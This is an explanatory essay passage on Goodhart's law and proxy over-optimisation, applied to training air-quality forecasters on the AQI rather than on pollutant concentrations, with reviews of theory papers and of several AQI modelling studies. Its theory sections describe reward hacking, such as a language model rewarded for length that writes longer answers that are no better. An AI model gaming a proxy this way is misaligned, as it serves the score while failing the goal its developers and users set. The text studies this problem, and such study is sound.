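A model trained on the AQI can score perfectly while getting the pollutants wrong, for example by swapping the sub-indices of ozone and PM2.5. As further training lowers the AQI error, the pollutant errors might fall too, level off, or start to rise. Only a rise would be over-optimisation, in which performance on the goal drops while performance on the proxy keeps improving. Theoretical work on Goodhart's law has mostly studied when this happens. That work can be applied to a forecaster by treating accurate predictions of every pollutant as the goal and accurate predictions of the AQI as the proxy.

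### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their examples include wind speeds and school tests but not air quality forecasts, to which some of the mechanisms apply better than others.

The regressional mechanism needs only a noisy proxy, because selecting candidates with high proxy scores also selects those with favourable noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point above average on the goal. The same effect occurs when a developer chooses among trained models. Suppose 20 models all have a true average AQI error of 10 points, and a test year measures each one independently with a standard error of 0.5. The best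 of them will appear to have an error of about 9.1. Among 1,000 such models, the best will appear to have an error of about 8.4, though its true error is still 10. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because the developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. The effect also does little damage, since the chosen model is worse than its score suggests but no worse than the others.

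In the extremal mechanism, optimisation reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A curve may look straight over the observed range and bend outside it, or the process itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for. Training selects among models rather than days, so the relevant region is the set of models with unusually low AQI error. In that set, AQI accuracy may no longer indicate pollutant accuracy, if some models score well because their pollutant errors cancel out. Whether training reaches such models is an open empirical question. A wildfire day is extreme in a different sense, because the extreme conditions come from the fire rather than from training. A bad forecast on that day is an ordinary extrapolation failure unless selecting models on AQI error made it worse.

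The causal mechanism requires someone to intervene. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model rewarded for length. Long answers may tend to be better only because informative answers are long, so the model writes longer answers that are no better. The same mechanism applies to a controller that restricts traffic to lower the AQI, but not to a forecast that nobody acts on. Forecasts that trigger action days lie somewhere between. They resemble Manheim and Garrabrant's case of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

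The adversarial mechanism requires another agent with its own goals. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The people who supply a forecasting network may have a stake in its score, although the network itself does not. If a city pays a contractor by AQI accuracy, the contractor has a reason to deliver the model with the best AQI score even if another model predicts the pollutants better. This problem comes from the contract and would arise with any training method.

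### Large discrepancies and the goal

None of the four descriptions gives the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

G is a candidate's score on the goal, M is its score on the proxy, and ξ is the discrepancy between the two scores. Optimisation is modelled as keeping only the candidates whose M exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold. In most of the results, ξ is independent of G, and the outcome then depends on the tail of ξ's distribution, which determines how often very large discrepancies occur.

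A small example shows why. Half of the candidates are good, with G = 1, and half are poor, with G = 0. The discrepancy has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.43 in both versions of the example. It is normally distributed in the first version and follows a power law in the second, where it is never below 0.5 and exceeds x with probability 1/(2x)³. The table shows the share of passing candidates that are good.

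| Bar on the proxy | Good candidates, normal discrepancy | Good candidates, power-law discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 77% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 96% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 89% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 58% |

To pass a bar of 3, a good candidate needs a discrepancy above 2 and a poor one needs a discrepancy above 3. Under the normal distribution, a discrepancy above 2 is about 19,000 times as likely as one above 3, so nearly everything that passes is good. Under the power law, it is only 3.4 times as likely. At a bar of 10, the power-law ratio falls to 1.4, so being good hardly helps a candidate pass, and nearly all the benefit of selecting at a lower bar is lost.

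El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the same pattern for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a power-law discrepancy, the average goal among the selected candidates rises as selection tightens, then falls back to its level without selection. When both goal and discrepancy are normal, the correlation between goal and proxy among the selected candidates also shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly. Their rough rule for the bad case is that, with an overall correlation of ρ, keeping a fraction of candidates smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, this fraction is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Heavy tails in the goal have the opposite effect. If extremely good candidates are more common than extremely large discrepancies, a very high proxy score is strong evidence of a good candidate.

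### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Independence is a poor assumption for an index, because the index is calculated from the quantities the forecaster should get right. The AQI is the maximum of the sub-indices, so its error can't exceed the largest sub-index error. If the goal G is minus the sum of the squared sub-index errors and the proxy is minus the squared AQI error, the discrepancy ξ always lies between 0 and −G. It is therefore zero when the pollutant predictions are perfect, and can be large only when they are bad.

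The two forecasts of the observed day in the opening example show the size of this effect. The mistaken forecast gave sub-indices of 37 for ozone and 126 for PM2.5, but the true values were 126 and 44. Its goal score is −(89² + 82²) = −14,645 and its proxy score is 0, so its discrepancy is 14,645. The forecast that was nearly right about both pollutants has a goal score of −130, a proxy score of −121 and a discrepancy of 9.

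Dependence can make matters far worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed discrepancies, and the average goal falls without limit as the bar on the proxy rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption for two particular pairings of goal and discrepancy. In one of them, both are normally distributed, with variances a and b and covariance c, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Above a high bar m, the average goal is then about

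(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

With a = 4 and b = 1, this is 0.8m when goal and discrepancy are unrelated, 0.71m when c = 1, and 1.0m when c = −1. In all three cases, the goal keeps rising with the bar even though its correlation with the proxy among the remaining candidates goes to zero, a pattern Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign.

In their other pairing, the goal is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and candidates with a low goal score tend to have a large, heavy-tailed discrepancy. If the chance of a discrepancy above x is 1/x², the average goal among candidates with a proxy score above 10 is about 1/100. If the chance is 1/x³, the average is about 1/1,000. Stricter selection pushes the average goal towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. A developer who knows only how heavy the tail is therefore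 can't tell how much harm to expect.

An AQI forecaster resembles the second pairing, since its large discrepancies also occur in bad candidates. But neither theorem covers it, because both apply to proxy scores that can rise without limit, and an AQI error can't go below zero. The harm from selecting on the AQI depends on which models have close to zero error. If 99 in 100 of them predict the pollutants well and one swaps them, the selection does little harm. The theorems don't give that proportion, which depends on the model, the training method and the weather at the site.

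### Proxies that omit part of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, and an agent given a proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts or videos. The designer values the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can't sum to more than 100. They start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources, the four values can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, a total of 20. The proxy can still increase, so the system continues to 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0. The total is then 14.1,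 lower than at the start, although the proxy has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

By their theorem, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. The theorem needs strong assumptions. The proxy must increase strictly with every attribute it counts, and the agent must optimise it completely. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which typically happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one concern among the reviewers was how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

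For a controller with a limited clean-up budget, non-dominant pollutants only partly fit the theorem as omitted attributes. Small changes in them don't affect the AQI, so the controller can let PM2.5 rise while it lowers ozone, but only until PM2.5 becomes dominant. To reach an AQI of 100 from the observed day, it could let PM2.5 rise from 8.0 to 35.4 µg/m3, but to reach an AQI of 50, it would have to bring PM2.5 back to 9.0 or less. The harm is therefore limited, and the limit falls with more optimisation, whereas under the theorem the harm would grow without limit. The AQI also breaks the theorem's assumption of a strictly increasing proxy, because it is the maximum of the sub-indices. When two pollutants tie for the highest sub-index, lowering only one leaves the AQI unchanged. Pollutants outside the formula, such as benzene, fit the theorem much better because the AQI puts no limit on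 them.

The fit is weaker still for a forecaster. Its "attributes" are the accuracies of its pollutant predictions. These compete only to the extent that the model is too small to represent all the pollutants well, so a larger model relaxes the constraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the omitted attributes don't change, and the proxy values the others as the person does, every gain on the proxy is a gain on the goal. A developer could approximate the first condition by giving each pollutant its own model, so that correcting the ozone forecast doesn't change the PM2.5 forecast. This would still not prevent the error in which an AQI loss adjusts the ozone forecast because ozone was wrongly predicted to be dominant, since that error damages the forecast of the pollutant in use, not an omitted one.

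### Hackable rewards

A stricter test is whether improving the proxy can ever lower the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) such that one scores higher on the first reward and lower on the second. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2, so the two rewards are hackable. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable here, because no set of rooms scores higher on it than another set while being worth less to the owner.

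An index can fail this test even with one pollutant, where a lower concentration always means a lower AQI. Suppose one traffic plan produces 8 µg/m3 of PM2.5 every day, and another produces 3 on half of the days and 15 on the rest. The variable plan has a higher mean concentration than the steady one (9 versus 8) but a lower mean AQI (39.3 versus 44.4). A controller that minimises the average AQI would therefore choose the more polluted plan.

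Skalse and colleagues show that almost any proxy can fail this way when policies can involve chance. If the agent may choose any mixture of actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Outside these two cases, some small shift in those frequencies raises one reward's sum and lowers the other's. Restricting the agent to policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this.

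For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist, provided that the frequencies with which the policies take their actions do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition to correct the original statement of the result. The result is mildly good news for a developer who chooses among twenty trained models, but the AQI may not be such a proxy.

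Hackability is also a very cautious standard, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true goal, however unlikely training is to move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe in practice, for instance under limited optimisation.

### The geometry of a rise and fall

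Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how optimising a proxy can come to lower the goal. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat sides. Each reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward measures how far its point lies in that direction. The angle between two directions measures how much the two rewards disagree.

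At first, training on the proxy moves in the proxy's direction, which also improves the goal if the angle between the two directions is less than 90°. Eventually the path reaches a side of the solid and has to turn. It then follows that side in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the goal.

In a two-dimensional version, a policy has non-negative coordinates x and y, with 2x + y at most 6. The proxy is x + 2y and the goal is x, so the angle between them is 63°. Training starts at (0, 0), hits the edge at (1.5, 3) and slides along it to the corner at (0, 6). The last column of the table shows another possible goal, −0.6x + 0.8y, at the same angle on the other side of the proxy.

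| Position | Proxy | Goal | Alternative goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge (1.5, 3) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Corner (0, 6) | 12 | 0 | 4.8 |

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the goal starts to fall. The developer must know an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and goal. Training should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, that threshold is 0.894 × 2.236 = 2.0. The gain is 2.24 on the way to the edge and 1.34 along it, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the goal is highest on the path.

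The last column shows how much following the rule can lose. If the alternative goal is the true one, training should continue to the corner, and the rule forgoes 3.3 of a possible 4.8. Both goals lie within the permitted angle, so the rule can't distinguish them and protects against the worse one.

To measure how often such drops occur, the team trained policies in small artificial worlds such as grids and trees, using proxies that blended the true reward with a second, random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell after some point as optimisation increased. This figure depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for deployed systems. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. If the developer's estimate of θ is too low, the rule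 is no longer guaranteed to prevent drops.

The geometry applies more directly to a controller than to a forecaster, because a forecaster's squared error isn't linear in any comparable quantity. If the archive contains concentrations, a forecaster's developer can also track pollutant errors on held-out days and stop training when those errors begin to rise, which is simpler than estimating an angle.

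### Is index training a Goodhart case?

There is a good argument that most of this theory has little to do with AQI forecasting. A forecaster that learns from a fixed archive doesn't change the air, and its AQI error can't go below zero. The main damage also exists before any optimisation, because AQI labels that don't distinguish ozone days from smoke days handicap a lightly trained model as much as a heavily trained one. On this view the harm is lost information, the remedy is better labels rather than less training, and calling it Goodhart's law would stretch the term. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* similarly objects that the regressional mechanism doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that including it makes any definition very broad.

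If lost information is the only problem, pollutant errors should fall during training and then level off above those of a model trained on concentrations. If over-optimisation is also occurring, they should fall and then rise while the AQI error is still falling. In the previous section's arithmetic, the ozone error rises for a single day, but over a whole year corrections from other days may prevent this.

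One answer to the objection is that optimisation can be strong even when the dataset is fixed. A developer runs thousands of gradient steps, compares many training runs and may then submit the best model to a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their score on shared test data. At every stage, the developer selects on the same index. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law because the error on the training data is a proxy for the error on new data.

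El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a choice among 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm. The measure used to choose among them underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape what users say they want, but its correlation with the goal is 0.8. The version with the highest measured score gets 986 on the goal, while the best available version gets 56,539. Selection alone was enough to cause this gap. But the simulated algorithm changes its users' preferences, and a forecaster has no such influence unless people act on its forecasts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about practice.

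Selecting models by AQI error can favour one that does worse on the rare days when the air is worst. Suppose a site has 360 clean days and 5 smoky ones a year. A new model's AQI error is 0.6 points smaller than its rival's on each clean day and 40 points larger on each smoky day. Its average absolute AQI error is 0.04 points lower, so it is selected. But on the smoky days, 40 points in the Unhealthy band correspond to 57 µg/m3 of PM2.5, while on the clean days 0.6 points correspond to only 0.11 µg/m3. The new model's average PM2.5 error is therefore 0.68 µg/m3 higher. The harm comes from choosing models by a score that gives smoky days too little weight. The labels aren't missing any information, since there is only one pollutant and the AQI can be converted back to its concentration. Only measurements can show whether a real group of candidates contains such a model.

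Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that trained systems miss even the objective their developers wrote down. They divide the shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because the model can't represent the ideal function, estimation error because the training data are a finite sample, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best parameters. The gap between the written objective and what the developers want adds to these errors. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can calculate in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful.

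Their argument is weaker for AQI forecasting than it may seem. A model trained on concentrations has the same three kinds of error, so they aren't specific to training on the index. Optimisation error may even protect the pollutant predictions, because a model that stops short of the lowest AQI loss has had less opportunity to exploit that loss. Estimation error is the most relevant of the three, since an archive with five smoky days a year contains little information about smoke. The claim that nobody can locate the turning point assumes that nobody can write down the goal, but a developer who has the measured concentrations can calculate pollutant accuracy directly and look for that point during training.

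## Modelling studies that compare AQI targets with pollutant targets

An AQI forecasting model can be trained on past AQI values, or it can be trained on pollutant concentrations and the AQI calculated from its predictions. Two studies that compared these methods on the same data found little difference in AQI accuracy. Neither could show how training on the AQI affects pollutant predictions, because the models trained on the AQI didn't predict pollutants.

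### Seven sites in London

Zhou, De and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison in *Data-driven Air Quality Characterisation for Urban Environments*, using hourly readings from seven sites in the London monitoring network. They used data from January to May in each year from 2013 to 2017, because those months had the most complete records. They calculated the AQI with the US formula, apparently from single hourly readings instead of the longer averages that the EPA prescribes.

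In the direct route, a model predicted each hour's AQI from the previous hour's AQI and the weather. In the pollutant route, it predicted concentrations from the previous hour's concentrations and the weather, which the formula then converted into an AQI. The comparison changes the inputs as well as the target, because the pollutant route usually starts from several concentrations and the direct route from one number. Zhou and colleagues ran each route with linear regression, logistic regression, support vector regression (a method that ignores errors below a set size) and NARX, a neural network for time series.

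The AQI predictions were scored in three ways. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors affect it most. Percentage error divides each error by the true value. Band accuracy is the share of predictions that fall in the right AQI category. The table shows which route produced the best model at each site.

| Site | Pollutants measured | Dominant pollutant (share of records) | Best RMSE | Best percentage error | Best band accuracy |
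|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush Green | NO2 | NO2 (100%) | Pollutant | Pollutant | Pollutant |
| Horley | NO2, PM10 | PM10 (80%) | Pollutant | Pollutant | Pollutant |
| Belvedere West | NO2, PM10, PM2.5, ozone | Ozone (69%) | Pollutant | Pollutant | Pollutant |
| Erith | NO2, PM10, PM2.5 | PM10 (90%) | Direct | Pollutant | Direct |
| Poles Lane | NO2, ozone | Ozone (86%) | Direct | Direct | Pollutant |
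| National Physical Laboratory | NO2, ozone | Ozone (88%) | Direct | Direct | Pollutant |
| Marylebone Road | NO2, PM10, ozone, CO, SO2 | NO2 (71%) | Direct | Pollutant | Direct |

The neural network had the lowest RMSE at six of the seven sites, three by each route, and direct linear regression had the lowest at the seventh, Erith. The direct route was therefore better on RMSE at four sites, while the pollutant route was better at five on both percentage error and band accuracy. Each of the four methods had the best band accuracy, alone or tied, at one or more sites. Zhou and colleagues recommend the pollutant route with the neural network and conclude that it had the lowest RMSE and percentage error on most of the data sets, but by their own count it had the lowest RMSE at only three of the seven sites.

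Rush Green should probably not count, because the two routes pose nearly the same problem there in different units. The site measures only one pollutant, so its AQI involves no maximum over pollutants, and that AQI almost always stays in the Good band, where the formula is a single straight line. Without Rush Green, the direct route leads 4 to 2 on RMSE and the pollutant route leads 4 to 2 on the other two scores.

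The direct route's lead on RMSE is expected, because its models are trained to reduce squared AQI error. The pollutant route's lead on percentage error may come partly from how that score is calculated. At Erith, Zhou and colleagues found that pollutant-route models were accurate when the AQI was low but missed by more when it was high. Percentage error gives less weight to misses at high AQI. It also generally favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can never be off by more than 100%. This may help plug-in forecasts, which tend to be low when two pollutants have similar sub-indices.

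The design also makes every score better than it would be in a real forecast. Zhou and colleagues assigned records to the training and test sets at random, so a typical test hour lies between two training hours with almost the same pollution levels. (The shares they report for the neural network, 75% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, add up to 105%.) The models also received the weather for the hour they were predicting, which a real forecaster would have to predict too. Both routes had these advantages, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the scores. But the data contain no summer, when ozone usually peaks, and deleting incomplete records removed half of the data at Erith and 41% at the National Physical Laboratory.

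The dominance rates determine how much a model can learn from AQI labels about the other pollutants. At Erith, NO2 and PM2.5 together set only 10% of the labels. At Belvedere West, the three pollutants other than ozone set 31%. The rates also depend on which monitors a site has. Poles Lane and the National Physical Laboratory measured no particles, so ozone's share there might have been lower with a full set of instruments.

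The figure for Erith is odd. Under the breakpoints of the time, an index of 50 corresponded to 54 µg/m3 of PM10 or 12 µg/m3 of PM2.5, so in clean air PM10 could be dominant only if its concentration was more than 4.5 times that of PM2.5. The ratio is usually lower. Erith is an industrial site and may have had a lot of coarse dust, but the paper may also have calculated the sub-indices differently from the EPA.

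The study reports pollutant errors for the models that predict pollutants but not for those that predict the AQI directly, so the two approaches can only be compared on their AQI predictions. Among the pollutant models, the neural network predicted NO2 best at nearly every site, but linear regression did better for PM10 at two of the four sites that measured it.

### Seven days in Wuhan

Also in 2018, Lin, Zhao and colleagues, in *Air quality forecasting based on cloud model granulation*, tested both routes on daily data from three districts of Wuhan. Their data contained sub-indices and the AQI but no concentrations, so for the pollutant route they predicted each sub-index and took the largest. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of taking the maximum, without the effect of the breakpoints used to convert concentrations to sub-indices.

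They tested three methods: support vector regression, a neural network, and their own algorithm, which summarises each window of several days by its mean and two measures of spread, then predicts the next window's summary. Testing each method in three districts gave nine comparisons of how often each route predicted the right AQI category. The two routes were equally accurate in six comparisons, the direct route was more accurate in two, and the pollutant route was more accurate in one.

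The models were trained on all of 2016 but tested only on January 1 to 7, 2017, so each day counts for 14.3 percentage points, and the paper's best result, 71.43%, is five days out of seven. The largest gap between the routes was two days, in the Ganghua district, where the new algorithm got three days right by the pollutant route and one by the direct route. Across all nine comparisons, each route got 22 of 63 predictions right.

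Pollutants contributed more evenly to the AQI in Wuhan than at most of the London sites. According to Lin and colleagues, PM2.5 and ozone mostly determined Wuhan's AQI, but NO2 and SO2 together accounted for roughly 20 to 30%. Results from AQI targets and pollutant targets should differ most in places like this, but a one-week test is far too short to detect a difference.

### Different targets can favour different models

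More recent studies tend to predict the AQI or the pollutants without comparing the two approaches. *Benchmark-Driven Model Selection for Forecasting over Open Gridded Urban Air-Quality Fields* (Hyso and Gjylapi, 2026) comes closest to a comparison. It forecasts the daily mean of PM2.5 and the daily maximum of the European AQI for eight Albanian cities, one to three days ahead. For each target, it compares models fitted to one city's history with models trained on all eight cities together.

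The shared models had a lower average AQI error than the single-city models at all three horizons, although the uncertainty was too large to separate the two groups clearly. The PM2.5 results were mixed, with the single-city models remaining competitive at some horizons. A developer selecting models by AQI error would therefore favour the shared models, but might choose differently by PM2.5 error. Part of this difference could come from comparing a daily maximum with a daily mean. The study also doesn't convert its PM2.5 forecasts to an AQI, which would require data on other pollutants.

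*Breaking the Regional Barrier* (2026) uses pollutant targets at a much larger scale. Its model, OmniAir, predicts six pollutants at 7,861 stations around the world. The paper cites the AQI as a reason to forecast several pollutants together, but trains and scores the model on concentrations. OmniAir had the lowest average error overall, though the rival model AirDualODE did slightly better on ozone, with a mean absolute error of 7.06 against 7.11. A single combined score would not have shown this difference.

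### The AQI formula as a term in the loss

In *Benchmarking Scientific Machine Learning Models for Air Quality Data*, Masud, Unnam and Ali (2026) put the AQI formula into the loss function. They used the EPA's daily records for Dallas County, Texas, from 2022 to 2024 to forecast the AQI 1, 7, 14 and 30 days ahead. They trained on the first 80% of the days and tested on the rest.

The benchmark has no maximum in it. PM2.5 and ozone have separate models, and each model predicts the AQI value for its own pollutant, averaged over the county's stations. The inputs are today's concentration and today's AQI. The loss is a weighted sum of two squared errors:

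L = λ_data × (ŷ − y)² + λ_formula × (ŷ − a)²

Here ŷ is the forecast, y is the AQI on the target day, and a is the AQI the formula gives for a measured concentration. The paper calls the second term physics guidance, although the formula is a regulatory convention, not a law of nature.

According to the paper's algorithm, a comes from the current day's concentration, even when the target is 30 days away. If the weights add up to 1, the forecast that minimises this loss is

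ŷ = λ_data × m + λ_formula × a

where m is the average AQI to expect on the target day. The formula term would therefore pull every forecast towards today's value. Suppose today's PM2.5 gives an AQI of 120 and the long-run average is 46, as in the Dallas data. Thirty days ahead, today's reading is almost useless, so the best forecast is about 46. With equal weights, the loss would be lowest at 83, and with all the weight on the formula term, at 120.

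The reported errors do not show this effect. The table gives the RMSE in AQI points for the paper's LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, with all the weight on one term or the other. The middle column estimates the error from repeating today's AQI as the forecast, based on how strongly AQI values that many days apart appear to be related.

| Horizon | PM2.5, data term only | PM2.5, formula term only | PM2.5, repeating today's AQI (estimate) | Ozone, data term only | Ozone, formula term only |
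|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10.63 | 10.63 | 12 | 19.50 | 19.49 |
| 7 days | 12.96 | 12.95 | 18 | 25.21 | 25.24 |
| 14 days | 12.54 | 12.54 | 18 | 23.97 | 23.97 |
| 30 days | 12.54 | 12.54 | 18 | 25.36 | 25.35 |

A model trained only to match today's AQI should have an error of about 18 points at 30 days, but the paper reports 12.54, the same as for a model trained on the true target. The printed loss therefore seems inconsistent with the reported results. The program may have calculated a from the concentration on the target day, which would fit the numbers. The formula would then return almost exactly the AQI label, so both terms would measure the same error and the weights would make no difference.

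On that reading, the formula term adds no information. Masud and colleagues conclude that it improves stability and accuracy, especially for PM2.5 at short horizons. But adding the term changed the RMSE by less than 0.1 AQI points in both of their neural networks, at every horizon and with every weighting, and sometimes made it worse. With about 220 test days, differences that small could easily be noise.

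The results at longer horizons can't show which training targets are better, because from seven days on the PM2.5 models did about as well as always forecasting the average. Some of the paper's normalised errors, which divide the squared error by the variance of the observed AQI, also look wrong. For PM2.5 at seven days, linear regression has an RMSE of 13.1 and a seasonal time-series model has 33.8. The paper lists both with a normalised error of about 1.0, but the time-series model's should be more than six times that of linear regression.

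The Dallas models in this benchmark output an AQI, so there is again no predicted concentration to compare with the measured one. The benchmark therefore also doesn't test the loss (g(ĉ) − g(c))² from the earlier sections, where the model outputs concentrations and the formula converts them.

### Near-perfect scores

Some AQI studies report scores that no ordinary forecast could reach. Masud and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ravindiran and colleagues of the Indian city of Visakhapatnam, in which a method based on decision trees had an R² of about 0.9998 and an RMSE of about 0.76 AQI points. R² is the share of the AQI's variation that the model accounts for. In Dallas, the one-day PM2.5 forecasts had an R² of about 0.34. Rounding the AQI to whole numbers alone produces an RMSE of 0.29, so an error of 0.76 leaves very little room for uncertainty about the weather.

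A model can reach such a score easily if its inputs include the pollutant concentrations of the day whose AQI it predicts. The AQI is a fixed function of those concentrations, so the model only has to learn the government's published breakpoints and the rule of taking the maximum. It can't forecast tomorrow's AQI without tomorrow's concentrations. This is a form of target leakage, in which the inputs contain information about the answer that a forecaster wouldn't have yet.

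A high score doesn't prove leakage. Masud and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason for the Visakhapatnam result, and only the dates of the inputs can show whether leakage occurred. A simple check for any study of this kind is to apply the official formula to the model's own inputs. If the formula predicts the AQI as well as the model does, the model hasn't forecast anything. Researchers can also replace each day's pollutant readings with those of the day before and see how far the score falls.

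Averaging periods can cause a milder version of the problem. Lin and colleagues note that China's index averages particle readings over the last 24 hours. Two such averages an hour apart share 23 of their 24 readings, so most of the readings that determine the next hour's particle sub-index are already known when a model predicts it.

Hyso and Gjylapi show how to avoid these problems. Their forecasts use only information available by the end of the day they are issued. They train at each of 18 forecast dates, 28 days apart, using only examples from the previous 365 days whose outcomes are already known. However, their data come from an atmospheric model, not monitors, so their results measure how well a forecast matches that model's estimate of air quality.

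Leakage could badly distort a comparison of the two routes. If the inputs included same-day pollutant readings, the pollutant route would only have to copy them, and the direct route would only have to learn the AQI formula. Both would appear very accurate, and any remaining difference would reflect how well the direct model had learned the formula's breakpoints.

### The missing experiment

None of these five studies trains a model on AQI error and then measures its concentration errors, though other studies in the large literature on air quality forecasting may do so. Without such a measurement, only arithmetic supports the swapped pollutants and misdirected corrections described in earlier sections, and the size of these effects in real models is unknown.

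The experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher would take one neural network that outputs a concentration for every pollutant, and train copies of it on the same inputs with different losses:

| Loss | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Squared concentration error, scaled for each pollutant | The baseline |
| Squared error in every sub-index | The effect of the breakpoints alone |
| Squared error in the AQI | The added effect of the maximum |
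| AQI error, using the recorded name of the dominant pollutant | How much of the damage that name repairs |

A study comparing AQI targets with pollutant targets should use measured concentrations and recalculate the AQI labels from them, using one breakpoint table and the official averaging periods. The test years should come after the training years. The researcher would then report the AQI error and each pollutant's error, broken down by AQI category and by whether the pollutant was dominant that day.

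If training on the AQI starts from random parameters, nothing ties the output labelled "ozone" to ozone, so large errors in that output would not be surprising. A more informative experiment would first train the network on concentrations until it forecasts them well, then switch to the AQI loss. A control copy would continue training on concentrations for the same number of steps, to separate the effect of the new loss from ordinary overfitting.

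In the runs that start from random parameters, measuring the errors at regular intervals would also reveal any over-optimisation, in which pollutant errors rise while the AQI error on held-out days is still falling. If a network trained on concentrations is switched to the AQI loss and its ozone error then rises while the control copy's does not, that would show that the AQI loss can damage good predictions. The ozone error might also barely change, if corrections on ozone days kept the ozone forecast accurate throughout.

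The sites should differ in how often one pollutant dominates. It isn't obvious whether the damage would be larger where a pollutant rarely sets the AQI, so the model's estimates of it are rarely corrected, or where two pollutants have similar sub-indices and the gradient often acts on the wrong one. London has sites of both kinds, and the worldwide archive used in *Breaking the Regional Barrier*, which has daily concentrations of six pollutants, would provide many more.

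A researcher could separately test the effect of using the AQI to select models. They would train perhaps 100 models on concentrations, pick the one with the lowest AQI error on a validation year and the one with the lowest concentration error, and compare the two on later years. This would show whether selecting by AQI, without training on it, favours models whose pollutant errors cancel out.

The test period would have to be much longer than the week used for Wuhan. If one model gets the category right and the other gets it wrong on one day in five, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 17 percentage points over 7 days and 2.3 points over a year. The true uncertainty would be larger, because bad air tends to last for several days. Testing forecasts of smoke would require the longest record, since a site with five smoky days a year provides only 50 in a decade. Computing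 power shouldn't be an obstacle for a small version, since Masud and colleagues ran their whole benchmark on a personal computer with 8 GB of memory.

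## Evidence from weather and climate forecasting

Nobody seems to have measured the pollutant errors of a model trained on the AQI, but since about 2022 weather forecasters have done something similar by training neural networks on standard accuracy scores and comparing the forecasts with real weather. Most of these models predict physical quantities such as wind or rain, so the proxy is the score rather than an index. El Niño forecasting is closer to the AQI case because forecasters train many of their models directly on a temperature index.

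### Which forecast scores best

Suppose that tomorrow's rainfall is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 24 mm. The table shows the expected error of three forecasts.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 162.7 | 8.0 | 47% |
| 4 mm | 134.7 | 7.3 | 61% |
| 10 mm | 98.7 | 9.3 | 203% |

Forecasting the mean, 10 mm, gives the lowest expected squared error, although that amount never occurs. Forecasting the median, 4 mm, gives the lowest expected absolute error, and forecasting 2 mm gives the lowest expected percentage error. Even a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would need to know which error measure would be used before choosing a number.

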